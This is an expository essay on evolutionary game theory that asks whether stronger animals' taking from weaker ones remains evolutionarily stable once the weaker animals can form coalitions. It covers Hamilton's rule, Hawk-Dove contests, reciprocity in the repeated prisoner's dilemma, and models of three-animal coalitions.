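# Can selfishness be evolutionarily stable once weaker animals cooperate?

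## What it means for selfishness to be stable

Animals of the same species compete for food, mates and territory, and the stronger often take these from the weaker. In some primates, carnivores, whales and dolphins, animals also fight side by side, so two that would each lose alone can win together. Evolutionary game theory can be used to ask whether taking from the weak survives that kind of cooperation, because it studies behaviour whose success depends on what other animals do. Its central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection.

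Three animals might feed in the same place, with the strongest taking food from the other two. Neither can reliably stop it alone, though together they could drive it off. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, describes such contests with two formulas. Each animal has a fighting ability (technically, resource-holding potential), which is its power to win a one-to-one contest. Its chance of beating a single opponent is its own ability divided by the sum of both animals' abilities. If the strong animal's ability is 3 and the others' are 2 each, it wins three contests in five against either of them. A coalition is two or more animals acting together against another. Its strength is the sum of its members' abilities multiplied by their synergy, a factor above 1 if they fight better as a team and below 1 if they get in each other's way. With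 synergy at 1, the two weaker animals have a joint strength of 4 and win four contests in seven. At 1.5, they win two in three. At 0.5, their joint strength is only 2, so they do no better together than one of them would alone.

Selfishness may be stable even when the weaker animals can defeat the strong one together. They may not attack, because a fight can injure the winners too and each would do best if the other took the risk. If they do attack, the strong animal still keeps the food in three contests out of seven at the middle value of synergy, which may be often enough to make selfishness worthwhile.

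### Taking, free riding and selfish genes

The word "selfish" has several meanings in this literature. The strong animal is selfish because it takes by force, so that it gains and its victims lose. One of the weaker animals might be selfish without taking anything by force, by hanging back while its partner attacks and then eating its share. Such an animal is a free rider, meaning that it shares the benefit of joint action without contributing to it.

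The word "selfish" is also applied to genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, pointed out that a gene for a behaviour spreads if the behaviour benefits the gene, whether or not it benefits the animal. An animal that feeds its sister to its own disadvantage may multiply copies of a gene they both carry. The gene can then be called selfish even though the animal gave food away.

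The question of whether selfishness can be stable is about whether taking can persist. Free riding also matters because it affects whether the weaker animals ever manage to combine against the taking. The gene-level sense of "selfish" doesn't help here, because it covers every trait that natural selection favours, including helping, so the answer would be "yes" by definition.

Behaviour is selfish if it raises the actor's fitness and lowers another's, whatever the actor's motive. Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of offspring, or of its genes, to later generations. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, add two conditions on how to count the effects. They must be measured over a whole lifetime, and they must be absolute gains or losses, such as more or fewer surviving young, rather than changes relative to the neighbours. An animal that gives up one offspring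 to deprive its rival of three has lost fitness, even though it has gained relative to the rival.

Suppose the strongest of the three animals at the feeding place eats well for a season, and its victims then combine and cripple it. If the injury loses it more offspring than the food gained it, the taking has lowered its own fitness as well as theirs, so under the lifetime condition it wasn't selfish. Since selfish acts benefit the actor by definition, the question is whether taking by force still benefits the taker once its victims may join forces.

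### Hamilton's classification and his rule

The standard classification of social acts, which goes back to *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964), has four categories, based on whether the actor and the animal it affects each gain or lose fitness.

| | The other animal gains | The other animal loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **The actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

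Hamilton's diagram named only altruism and selfishness, and he put a question mark beside each because the outcome of selection isn't obvious in those two cases. He added the term "spite" some years later, and West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining box.

The same act can be classified differently depending on which animal is considered. When the two weaker animals attack the strong one and all goes well for them, the attack is mutually beneficial between the partners and selfish towards the target. Cooperation among the weak therefore does not in itself end selfishness, and may only change who takes from whom. Also, not every benefit to a neighbour is cooperation. West and colleagues give the example of an elephant whose dung feeds a beetle. The beetle gains, but selection did not shape the elephant's digestion for the beetle's sake. They reserve "cooperation" for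 behaviour that selection favours at least partly because of its effect on the recipient. A weak animal that attacks a robber purely to save its own meal, and happens to save its neighbour's too, provides only a by-product benefit.

Altruism looks as though it should never evolve, and Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which it can. Selection favours a costly act of help if

r × b > c

where b is the gain to the recipient, c is the loss to the actor, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries a copy of a given gene of the actor's through common descent. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings, one eighth for first cousins and practically zero for unrelated animals. Suppose an animal gives up food worth one offspring to itself, and the food brings the recipient three. If the recipient is a full sibling, r × b is 1.5, which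 exceeds the cost of 1, and selection favours the gift. For a half-sibling the product is 0.75 and selection opposes it.

The same arithmetic applies to taking, with the signs reversed. Selection favours taking if the taker's gain exceeds r times the victim's loss. If an animal gains one offspring by taking from a full sibling, who loses three, selection acts against the taking because half of three is 1.5, which is more than 1. Selection favours the same theft from a half-sibling, because a quarter of three is only 0.75. Kinship therefore limits selfishness without eliminating it, and Hamilton stated explicitly that it can be worthwhile to deprive many distant relatives for a small advantage. Kinship places no limit on taking between unrelated animals, so any taking that leaves the taker better off will spread unless the victims or others respond in a way that stops it.

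Hamilton's model was not built to explain whether selfishness is stable, which depends on what other animals are doing. It assumes that the size of an effect doesn't depend on the recipient's genes or condition. Hamilton admitted that this rarely suits taking, where rivals more plausibly divide a resource in proportion to their competitive abilities. He also noted that a gene with large selfish effects can spread while it is rare but must become milder in its effects as it becomes common. A robber can always find a victim among peaceful animals but mostly meets conflict among other robbers.

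### The test of stability

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) brought the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) into general use in the study of animal conflict. A strategy here is a rule of behaviour that an animal can inherit, and it need not involve reasoning. The payoff of a contest is its effect on fitness. Maynard Smith observed in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) that this makes game theory easier to apply to animals than to people, because the effects of food, injury and lost time can all be measured as changes in fitness.

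Write E(S,T) for the payoff that an animal using strategy S can expect when it meets one using T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

- E(S,S) > E(T,S), or
- E(S,S) = E(T,S) and E(S,T) > E(T,T).

While T is rare, nearly every animal meets an S, so payoffs against S matter most. If S and T do equally well against S, the occasional meetings with T decide between them, and S is stable only if it does better against T than T does against itself.

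The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses a small game to show why the tie needs its own condition, and the game fits the two weaker animals well. Suppose chance pairs them from a large population, and each gets 1 unit of fitness if they fail to act together and 2 if they succeed. Call the strategies Abstain and Join. If a Joiner with an unwilling partner goes back to feeding, it gets 1, like everyone else, so Abstain ties with Join in a population of Abstainers. But two Joiners who meet get 2 each, while an Abstainer paired with a Joiner gets 1, so Abstain fails the second condition. A few Joiners can appear by chance, and they spread once they begin to meet each other.

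Now suppose an animal loses a tenth of a unit, through a scratch or a missed mouthful, when it tries to join forces and fails. A rare Joiner gets 0.9 among Abstainers who get 1, so Abstain is stable. Join is stable too, because a rare Abstainer gets 1 among Joiners who get 2. The population keeps whichever habit it started with, unless something pushes the share of Joiners above one in eleven, where their average payoff overtakes the Abstainers'. Living among relatives might do this, because a rare Joiner paired with a full sibling would find another Joiner about half the time.

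In this game, the weaker animals would all be twice as well off if they combined, but selection may still leave them as they are, so that the strong one can keep taking from them. A strategy is stable if it resists rare alternatives, and it can do that while being bad for nearly every animal that uses it. If an Abstainer could share what its partner has fought for, the game might become a prisoner's dilemma, in which an animal does better by abstaining whatever the other does.

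Simpler contests can also have more than one stable strategy. Maynard Smith considered two animals that can tell which of them arrived first at a territory. "The first arrival stays and the later one leaves" is stable, and so is the reverse, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. Whichever convention is established first will continue.

A mixture of behaviours can also be stable. In the Hawk-Dove game, which goes back to Maynard Smith and Price, a Hawk attacks and fights until it is hurt or its opponent gives way, while a Dove retreats from any attack but shares equally with another Dove. Suppose the food is worth 40 and an injury takes away 60. Two Hawks, each equally likely to get hurt, average −10. A Hawk takes the full 40 from a Dove, which gets nothing, and two Doves get 20 each. A rare Hawk does better than the Doves around it, and a rare Dove among Hawks does better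 by staying out of fights. The mixture is stable when animals act as Hawks two thirds of the time, which is the value of the food divided by the loss from injury. Both behaviours then earn about 6.7 on average. The arithmetic is the same whether each animal varies its behaviour or two thirds of the animals are always Hawks.

A population of doves alone would have averaged 20, so here too selection leaves the group much worse off than it could be. Taking by force persists without taking over, so selfishness may be stable at a certain frequency. Some games have no stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors every choice loses to another, and when Maynard Smith's colleagues simulated a population playing a three-strategy game without an ESS, it cycled and never settled.

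### Inherited acts and inherited ways of learning

The discussion so far has assumed that animals inherit their behaviour, but many real animals learn, and this changes what selection acts on. One animal might inherit a habit of robbing any weaker neighbour, while another inherits a rule to rob weaker neighbours but stop if this keeps leading to a beating. The two behave identically unless victims combine. When victims do combine, the learner stops robbing within its own lifetime, without any genetic change, and may start again when the coalition breaks up. The test of stability then applies to the learning rule rather than to robbery itself, and a stable rule may well produce robbery in one place and restraint in another.

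Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, made this sort of argument about kin. An animal that helps all its neighbours alike may gain barely as much as it loses. One that could learn which were close relatives, and help only those, would gain at once, so selection would favour the ability to learn the difference. Hamilton's evidence came from seabirds. Herring gull parents accept strange chicks for two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests. Among tropical terns, the ground-nesting sooty terns learn to recognise their young in about four days, while noddies, whose chicks sit in trees, never do. The learning appears where parents would otherwise risk caring for another pair's chicks. Hamilton doubted that such discrimination could go very far among distant relatives,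 where there is less to gain from it.

In their early models of fighting, Maynard Smith and Price assumed that contestants remember nothing of previous contests, which rules out learning, grudges and reputations. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the "evolution" in evolutionary game theory can be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms over time. The same equations may then describe how a habit spreads by imitation, but such a habit need not raise anyone's fitness.

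### From the good of the species to individual advantage

The idea that the weak can overcome the strong by combining is much older than the theory. In the seventeenth century the English philosopher Hobbes argued in *The Leviathan* that the weakest man can kill the strongest "by confederacy with others that are in the same danger with himself", though he also thought that a multitude in which everyone follows his own judgement gets in its own way. He made an exception for bees and ants, whose private good he took to be the same as the common good. In *Mutual Aid*, the Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin (1902) extended the exception to much of the animal kingdom. He had looked in Siberia for bitter struggle between members of the same species and had not found it, and he thought an instinct of sociability led animals to do things like form a ring against wolves. He thought such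 instincts helped to preserve the species, but this does not explain why an animal that let the others form the ring would not do better still. Explanations of that kind remained respectable for another sixty years. The zoologist Julian Huxley, for example, argued that most animal fights are harmless because serious ones would threaten the survival of the species. Hamilton objected in 1963 that an advantage to the group cannot change how selection works within it, and that selection between groups is slow. By then, according to *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's later book, thinking in terms of the good of the species was already going out of date and would soon be replaced by thinking in terms of the good of the individual. Restraint then became hard to explain, because an animal that fought without limits might be expected to win more. Yet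 male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not strike an opponent that has turned its side to them. Maynard Smith and Price set out to show that limited fighting could benefit the individual that practised it, and they began with contests between two animals.

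## Models of two animals: fighting and repeated helping

Biologists usually explain limited fighting with the Hawk-Dove game. Maynard Smith and Price, who are usually credited with it, reported a computer simulation of five strategies in their 1973 paper. The game with only Hawks and Doves came later, so the credit is not strictly correct, as Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology*. The two-strategy game is still the better place to start, because its stable outcome follows from a few lines of algebra.

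### Contests between equals

Let V be the value of the prize and C the cost of an injury, both measured in fitness. A Hawk averages (V − C)/2 against another Hawk and gets V against a Dove. A Dove gets nothing against a Hawk and averages V/2 against another Dove. If a share p of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are:

- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Hawks average (V − pC)/2 more than Doves, where V is the value of the prize, C is the loss from injury and p is the fraction of animals that are Hawks. Hawks therefore do better than Doves when p is below V/C and worse when it is above, so the population settles at p = V/C. If the prize is worth 2 and the loss from injury is 4, half the animals are Hawks. Both types then average 0.5, although a population of only Doves would average 1.

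If instead every animal acts as a Hawk with probability V/C, any other strategy does equally well against them, so stability depends on the second condition for an ESS, that the resident strategy does better against a mutant than the mutant does against itself. For a mutant that acts as a Hawk with probability t, the difference is C(V/C − t)²/2. This is positive for every t except V/C, so the mixed strategy is stable.

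All this assumes that an injury lowers fitness by more than the prize raises it. If V exceeds C, a Hawk does better than a Dove whatever its opponents do, and the whole population fights.

Maynard Smith and Price's simulation tested whether animals with dangerous weapons might do better by limiting their use. The contestants took turns, and each could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. A dangerous move had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 if seriously injured, and gained up to 20 for the time saved by a short contest. Hawk always fought dangerously, while Mouse never did and fled from any opponent that fought that way. Bully attacked opponents that fought conventionally but backed down if they fought back. Retaliator fought conventionally unless its opponent attacked, and then it attacked too. Prober-Retaliator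 did much the same but occasionally attacked first, and kept attacking if the opponent did not respond.

The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Among Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points and a Mouse 19.5, so Hawk was not stable. Among Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29.0 and a Hawk −18.1. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and that individual advantage alone could explain restraint.

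In their figures, a Mouse among Retaliators also averages 29.0, because neither ever starts a dangerous fight. For the same reason, the two do equally well against Mice. Retaliator is therefore not quite stable by the strict definition, since nothing prevents Mice from becoming more common by chance. Once Mice exceed 7 percent, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type, because it averages 56.7 points against a Mouse. Cooperation in repeated games has the same weakness, in that a harmless variant can spread and make room for one that exploits it.

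Whether restraint is the better strategy also depends on what an animal loses by retreating. The simulation assumed that it lost nothing, because it would have other chances to mate. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would be the best strategy if an animal lost as much by retreating as by being seriously injured, as it might if it fought only once in its life. Leimar and McNamara think that later work has confirmed this, and that an animal's future prospects explain dangerous fighting better than the threat of retaliation does. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably relatives, because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

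Population size also affects whether Hawks do well. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, observe that a Hawk can never end up with less than its opponent, however badly the fight hurts them both. In a very small population this is enough to favour the Hawk, because harming one rival noticeably increases an animal's own share of the next generation. With a prize of 3 and an injury penalty of 10, they calculated that a single Hawk was more likely to take over than by chance alone in populations of up to about 13, and less likely in larger ones. They found little evidence on whether small populations are more aggressive. Small populations also often consist of close relatives, which should reduce aggression.

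When neither animal can injure the other, the one prepared to continue longer wins. No fixed limit is stable, because a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every time. Maynard Smith and Price showed that the stable strategy is to choose the limit at random. Let V be the value of the prize and x the most time and energy an animal will spend, measured in the same units. The probability density of x is then (1/V)e^(−x/V), so short limits are common and very long ones are rare. Each animal wins half its contests, gaining V/2 on average, but also spends V/2 on average, so together the two use up the prize's entire value.

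### When one animal is stronger

These contestants are equally strong, so none of the models yet describes taking from the weak. Suppose instead that the stronger animal wins a fight with probability q. The weaker one gets nothing if it retreats, and if it fights it can expect (1 − q)V − qC. Fighting a determined opponent therefore pays only if

(1 − q)V > qC

In the earlier example of three animals at a feeding place, the strongest beat either of the others three times in five. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury takes away 4, a weaker animal that fights the strongest gains 0.8 and loses 2.4 on average, a net loss of 1.6. Fighting would make sense only if the weaker animal were hungry enough to value the food at more than 6.

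In a population where every animal follows the rule "fight if stronger, retreat if weaker", the stronger animal in a pair gets 2 because its opponent retreats. If it behaved like a Dove, it would have to share and would get only 1. The weaker animal gets 0 by retreating and would get −1.6 by fighting. Breaking the rule lowers an animal's payoff in either position, so the rule satisfies the first condition for an ESS.

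This form of selfishness is stable and peaceful. No animal is injured, and the average payoff is 1, the same as in a population of Doves. But an animal stronger than most of its neighbours eats at nearly every meeting, while one weaker than most rarely eats. When animals compete in pairs, strength is an advantage, and the weaker animal can do no better than give way.

The opposite rule, in which weaker animals always fight and stronger ones always retreat, can also be stable in this model. A stronger animal that broke the rule by fighting would expect 1.2 − 1.6, a loss of 0.4, so it would do better to retreat. The rule stops being stable only when the stronger animal wins more than two-thirds of fights. It is hard to see how the rule would become established, though. In the population of half Hawks and half Doves, an animal stronger than its opponent averages 0.8 by fighting and 0.5 by holding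 back, while a weaker one averages 0.2 by fighting and 0.5 by holding back. Selection in that population therefore favours fighting when stronger and holding back when weaker.

An animal can follow such a rule only if it can tell which of the two is stronger. According to Leimar and McNamara, the biologist Geoffrey Parker argued that harmless displays and pushing contests evolved for this purpose, and that fights become dangerous mainly when the opponents are too closely matched for a display to show which is stronger. Red deer stags fit this pattern well, since they roar, then walk in parallel, and only then lock antlers, leaving the riskiest and most informative test for last. Roaring is a reliable signal because a weak stag can't produce the roar of a strong one. A model in which each contestant samples its relative strength, with some error, agreed broadly with fights between males of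 the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*. Animals may know less than this model assumes, since in many species they might learn mainly about their own condition, or mainly about their opponent's.

Field evidence also favours strength and motivation over arbitrary convention. In an early experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold sunlit patches of forest floor, a researcher netted the owner of a patch and released it after another male had moved in. The newcomer always won, which seemed to confirm that butterflies follow a rule of "the owner stays". Later observers found that owners that left and returned of their own accord usually won their patch back. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win because they are better fighters or value the territory more.

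Most animals that live in groups meet the same rivals repeatedly, which allows another outcome. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues, 2011) simulated groups of ten animals that differed in strength. Every pair competed for a resource ten times in each generation. The animals inherited how soon they tended to give up in a fight and how winning or losing changed their readiness to fight the same opponent again.

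When the resource was valuable, every population evolved stable dominance, in which winners became more willing to fight and losers less willing. When it was worth little, some populations evolved dominance and others evolved turn-taking, in which the winner of one contest stood aside in the next. Dominance-seekers did better than turn-takers when the two met, because they fought for longer. Turn-takers did better with each other than dominance-seekers did, because they hardly fought. Each strategy could therefore keep the other out once it was common. Low stakes make it possible for unequal animals to share equally, but don't guarantee it. Franz and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether real animals divide food in this way.

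### Helping once and helping repeatedly

A turn-taker gives up a meal partly to avoid a fight. Helping is harder to explain when the helper loses something and gains nothing at the time. Suppose two neighbours can each give the other help worth b by giving up c, where b is greater than c. If both help, each gains b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, it loses c and the other gains b. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which withholding help is usually called "defection". A defector takes nothing by force, so it is more like a free rider than a robber.

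In a single round, defection is the only ESS, because an animal saves c by defecting whatever its partner does. A rare helper in a population of defectors gets −c while the defectors get 0, so it cannot spread. Defectors can invade a population of helpers, since a rare defector gets b while the helpers get b − c. Helping some of the time is also unstable, because a mutant that never helps receives just as much from its partners and never loses c.

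Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round the same two animals meet again with probability w, so that they can expect 1/(1 − w) rounds together. Tit for tat is the strategy of helping in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the previous one. Two animals that use it help each other throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A constant defector gets b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat resists constant defection if

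(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

which simplifies to w > c/b. A subtler cheat might defect and help in alternate rounds, but the condition for resisting it is the same.

If help adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the helper's, w must exceed one third. When w is 0.9, partners interact for ten rounds on average, and the total payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | With tit for tat | With always help | With always defect |
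|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always help | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Always defect | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players gets 3 while they get 20, so tit for tat can resist defection. Constant defection can also resist tit for tat, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets −1 while they get 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity could still get started in a population without it if tit-for-tat players met each other more often than they would by chance. If a share k of their meetings are with each other, they average 20k − (1 − k), which is above zero once k exceeds 1 in 21. The defectors still average almost zero, because nearly all their meetings are with other defectors.

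The threshold of one meeting in 21 is easy to reach. If a rare animal with the gene for tit for tat interacts only with first cousins, about one in eight of them will carry it too. Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players by grouping together in the same way. They get nothing from each other and at most 3 from a tit-for-tat player, far less than the 20 that tit-for-tat players get from each other.

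Axelrod also held two computer tournaments in which researchers entered strategies for the repeated game, and tit for tat won both. Leimar and McNamara see little reason to think such tournaments are particularly relevant to biology, but the argument about clusters doesn't depend on the tournaments.

### Why no strategy is strictly stable

Tit for tat resists constant defection but isn't an ESS. In the table, an animal that always helps does exactly as well as tit for tat, both against tit-for-tat players and against other unconditional helpers. Tit for tat therefore fails the second condition, which requires it to do strictly better against unconditional helpers than they do against each other. Because the payoffs are equal, the number of unconditional helpers can rise or fall by chance. If they come to make up more than 17/27 of the population (about 63 percent), a rare defector can exploit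 them enough to average more than 20, and defection spreads.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, extended the point to every strategy that prescribes a definite act in each situation. In 1994, Lorberbaum dealt with strategies that leave some acts to chance. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* refers to a series of such proofs over fifteen years, which apply when partners stay together for long periods.

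Some situations never arise when two animals use the same strategy. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, never defect against each other, so neither has to respond to a defection. A mutant that differs only in how it would respond behaves just like the others, so selection cannot act on the difference.

Constant defection has the same weakness. A mutant might defect in the first round and copy its partner after that. Among constant defectors it never helps anyone, so it does as well as they do and may become more common by chance. Now suppose a second mutant helps in the first two rounds regardless, and then copies. The first mutant copies this help, so the two help each other from the second round on. With the payoffs above, the second mutant earns 17 when paired with the first and −1.9 when paired with a constant defector, so it can spread once the first makes up about a tenth of the population.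 In these examples defection is more fragile than tit for tat, which can tolerate up to 63 percent unconditional helpers.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, found that the repeated game has no ESS but many neutrally stable strategies. No rare mutant does better than these strategies, but some do equally well. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), by the same authors, examines how long such strategies last, using simulations that place no limit on how complex a strategy can become. The benefit and cost of help were again 3 and 1, with 1 added to every payoff, and partners met again with probability 0.75. The populations alternated between cooperation and defection. In populations of more than 500, over 80 percent of the moves away from a stable state began with a harmless variant that allowed another to invade, and in populations of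 1,000 all of them did.

García and van Veelen also discuss "extortion" strategies, which can ensure that their user always gets, for example, twice as much as its partner. These come closer to the behaviour of a strong animal that lives off a weak one. They can help a population move out of defection, but they are never the end point of evolution. If two extorters each insist on getting twice as much as the other, both get nothing.

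These results count equally against permanent selfishness and permanent cooperation, but they don't show how long either phase lasts, which depends partly on how often new strategies appear. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a population of constant defectors, unconditional helpers and tit-for-tat players, and slightly lowered tit for tat's score to reflect the effort of keeping track of its partner. Without mutation, the defectors always took over. When one strategy could mutate into another, even in only one direction, the population could cycle indefinitely from defection to tit for tat to unconditional help and back.

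Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, varied how often animals in a population of 100 took up a new strategy at random. When these mutations were very rare, defection prevailed if the recipient of help gained less than twice what the helper lost. At mutation rates between 1 and 3 percent, cooperation was common even when the recipient gained only slightly more than the helper lost. Frequent mutation produces enough reciprocators to help each other get started. It also keeps producing a few defectors, which harm unconditional helpers more than reciprocators and so stop the helpers from increasing by chance.

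Tkadlec and colleagues justify such high rates with experiments in which people often try something new. Genetic mutations that produce a complete new strategy must be far rarer, so the result applies more readily to behaviour that animals learn or copy than to behaviour they inherit.

### How mistakes restore stability

The proofs assume that animals never make mistakes. Boyd dropped this assumption after his paper with Lorberbaum. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) showed that a strategy can be an ESS if there is always some chance of a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of acts. Mistakes make every situation arise eventually, so a mutant that would respond differently in any of them at some point does so, and does worse as a result.

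Ordinary tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two partners defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they go on retaliating in turn. In a modified version called contrite tit for tat, an animal that has defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation and keeps helping, after which both partners help again. The partner that retaliates receives help in that round without giving any. An unconditional helper in its place would lose fitness by helping and gain nothing extra in return. It therefore does slightly worse every time its partner makes a mistake, and its numbers no longer drift.

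Boyd found that constant defection is also stable under these conditions. Mistakes allow either selfishness or cooperation to last, depending on where the population started. Leimar and McNamara report that there are many fairly simple ESSs once players make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, though, a variant that does worse only when mistakes occur is at a very slight disadvantage, and chance could outweigh that disadvantage in a small population.

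Whether cooperation is stable also depends on the timing of the exchange. The well-known strategy win-stay lose-shift repeats its last act if that turned out well and otherwise changes it. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, it is evolutionarily stable when partners act at the same moment, mistakes are rare and the benefit of help is large enough relative to what the helper gives up. If partners act in turn and remember only the last round, no strategy that sustains full cooperation is evolutionarily stable. Two animals that take turns grooming each other are closer to this second case. Leimar and McNamara doubt more broadly whether the repeated prisoner's dilemma in any form resembles what animals typically do in nature.

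### Learning for one's own payoff

In these models an animal has its strategy from the start. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) instead models players that learn their strategies, and examines which way of learning evolution would favour. Each player had one probability of helping in the first round and four for later rounds, one for each combination of what the two players had done in the previous round. After each repeated game, a player considered a small random change to these probabilities. A "selfish learner" adopted the change only if it increased the learner's own payoff.

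Under the alternative rule, the learner mostly adopted changes that increased the two players' total payoff when their payoffs were nearly equal. When the payoffs were far apart, it mostly adopted changes that narrowed the gap, which protected it from exploitation.

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners from random starting points, in a game where helping added 2 to the partner's payoff and took 1 from the helper's. About 6 percent of pairs ended up helping each other, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When just one of the two learners switched to the fairer rule, most pairs ended up helping each other. The switch worked even when both learners began by always defecting, a state two selfish learners never escaped. When both defect, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fairer learner occasionally tries helping. It gradually makes its help depend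 on what its partner does, until helping is the partner's most profitable reply and the partner learns to help purely for its own gain.

McAvoy and colleagues next let the learning rules compete. When the rules changed much more slowly than the strategies, so that each pair's behaviour settled before selection acted on the rules, selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games, and other rules repeatedly invaded it. When rules and strategies changed at similar speeds, selfish learning won. A learner that gives up early gains to change its partner's behaviour benefits only if the partnership lasts long enough.

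"Selfish" here describes what the learner tries to increase, rather than the effect of its behaviour on fitness. The fairer rule succeeds because its user ends up with a higher payoff. By Hamilton's classification the outcome is mutual benefit, so the result does not show that natural selection favours animals that lose by helping. The fairer rule also requires a player to compare its partner's payoff with its own, which would be hard for most animals. Even in the simulations, some pairs in which both players used the fairer rule settled on the worse outcome in the stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does.

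### What a third animal would change

In a contest between two animals, the weaker one can fight alone or give way, and its chance of winning depends only on their relative strength. Reciprocity does not give it much more power. Tit for tat works by withholding help, which is effective against a partner that needs help in return, but a strong animal that lives by taking food may not need any. Neither kind of model can include a bystander that gains from a fight it stayed out of.

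With three animals, the odds of winning a fight depend on who joins in. A second weak animal might attack alongside the first, hang back, or side with the strong one in return for some of the food. At the feeding place, a joint attack could turn the odds against the strong animal, so "retreat if weaker" may no longer be the best rule for a weak animal with an ally. Whether the other weak animal joins the attack depends on what it stands to gain by fighting.

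## Models of coalitions: when two weaker animals join against the strongest

Three animals with fighting abilities of 5, 4 and 3 can pair up in three ways. In a revolutionary coalition, both partners rank below their target, so the 4 and the 3 attack the 5. In a conservative coalition, both rank above the target, so the 5 and the 4 attack the 3. In a bridging coalition, one partner ranks above the target and one below, so the 5 and the 3 attack the 4. Only a revolutionary coalition threatens the strongest animal, while the other two kinds help the strongest animal take from a weaker one. In most of the groups of male primates that Ihara tabulated, conservative coalitions were more common than revolutionary ones.

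Two weaker animals can also win most of their fights against the strongest and still each get less food than it does, because they have to share. In the earlier example, with abilities of 3, 2 and 2 and a synergy of 1, the weaker two average two sevenths of the food each if they split it equally, while the strongest averages three sevenths. At a synergy of 1.5, all three average one third. Under Ihara's formula for winning, and ignoring injuries, the strongest animal gets less than each attacker only if the attackers' joint strength is more than twice its own. This requires a synergy above 1, because each attacker is weaker than the strongest animal.

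### Looking for an ally without knowing the rivals

*Coalition formation* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) models three animals competing for one resource. Their strengths are drawn at random, and each knows its own strength but not its rivals'. An animal tries to form a coalition, at some loss to itself, if its strength is below a threshold it inherits, and otherwise fights alone. When fewer than two try, all three fight separately. When two try, they fight the third together and split the resource equally if they win. When all three try, they share it equally without a fight.

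Because animals inherit the threshold, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt could look for evolutionarily stable thresholds, and they found three kinds. If seeking an ally lowers an animal's fitness by more than a certain amount, it is stable for every animal to fight alone, because a rare seeker would lose fitness without finding a partner. If seeking lowers fitness by less than a second critical amount, it is stable for every animal to seek an ally, and all three share. The third kind is an intermediate threshold, at which only the weaker animals seek allies. Two animals fight against one only in this case, and the coalition is always revolutionary because both partners are below the threshold and their opponent is above it.

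When all three animals share, the strongest gets a third of the resource, like the others, and no animal takes any by force. Sharing lasts only if a strong animal does better with a third of the resource and no fight than by holding out against two allied opponents. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found three-way sharing less likely when animals differ greatly in strength or when dominating opponents brings a large benefit. The same conditions make it less likely that every animal fights alone, so coalitions of two against one become more likely.

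Such coalitions are also more likely when synergy is below 1, meaning that the partners get in each other's way. Two animals can gang up on a third only if the third stays out of the alliance, and it has more reason to stay out when the other two fight poorly together. Suppose the third has an ability of 6 and the others have 2 each. Under Ihara's formula, it beats the pair in 43 percent of fights if their synergy is 2, in 60 percent if it is 1 and in 75 percent if it is 0.5. If it sought an alliance instead, it would get a third of the food without a fight. Given the risk of injury, a 43 percent chance of winning may not be worth a fight, but a 75 percent chance probably is.

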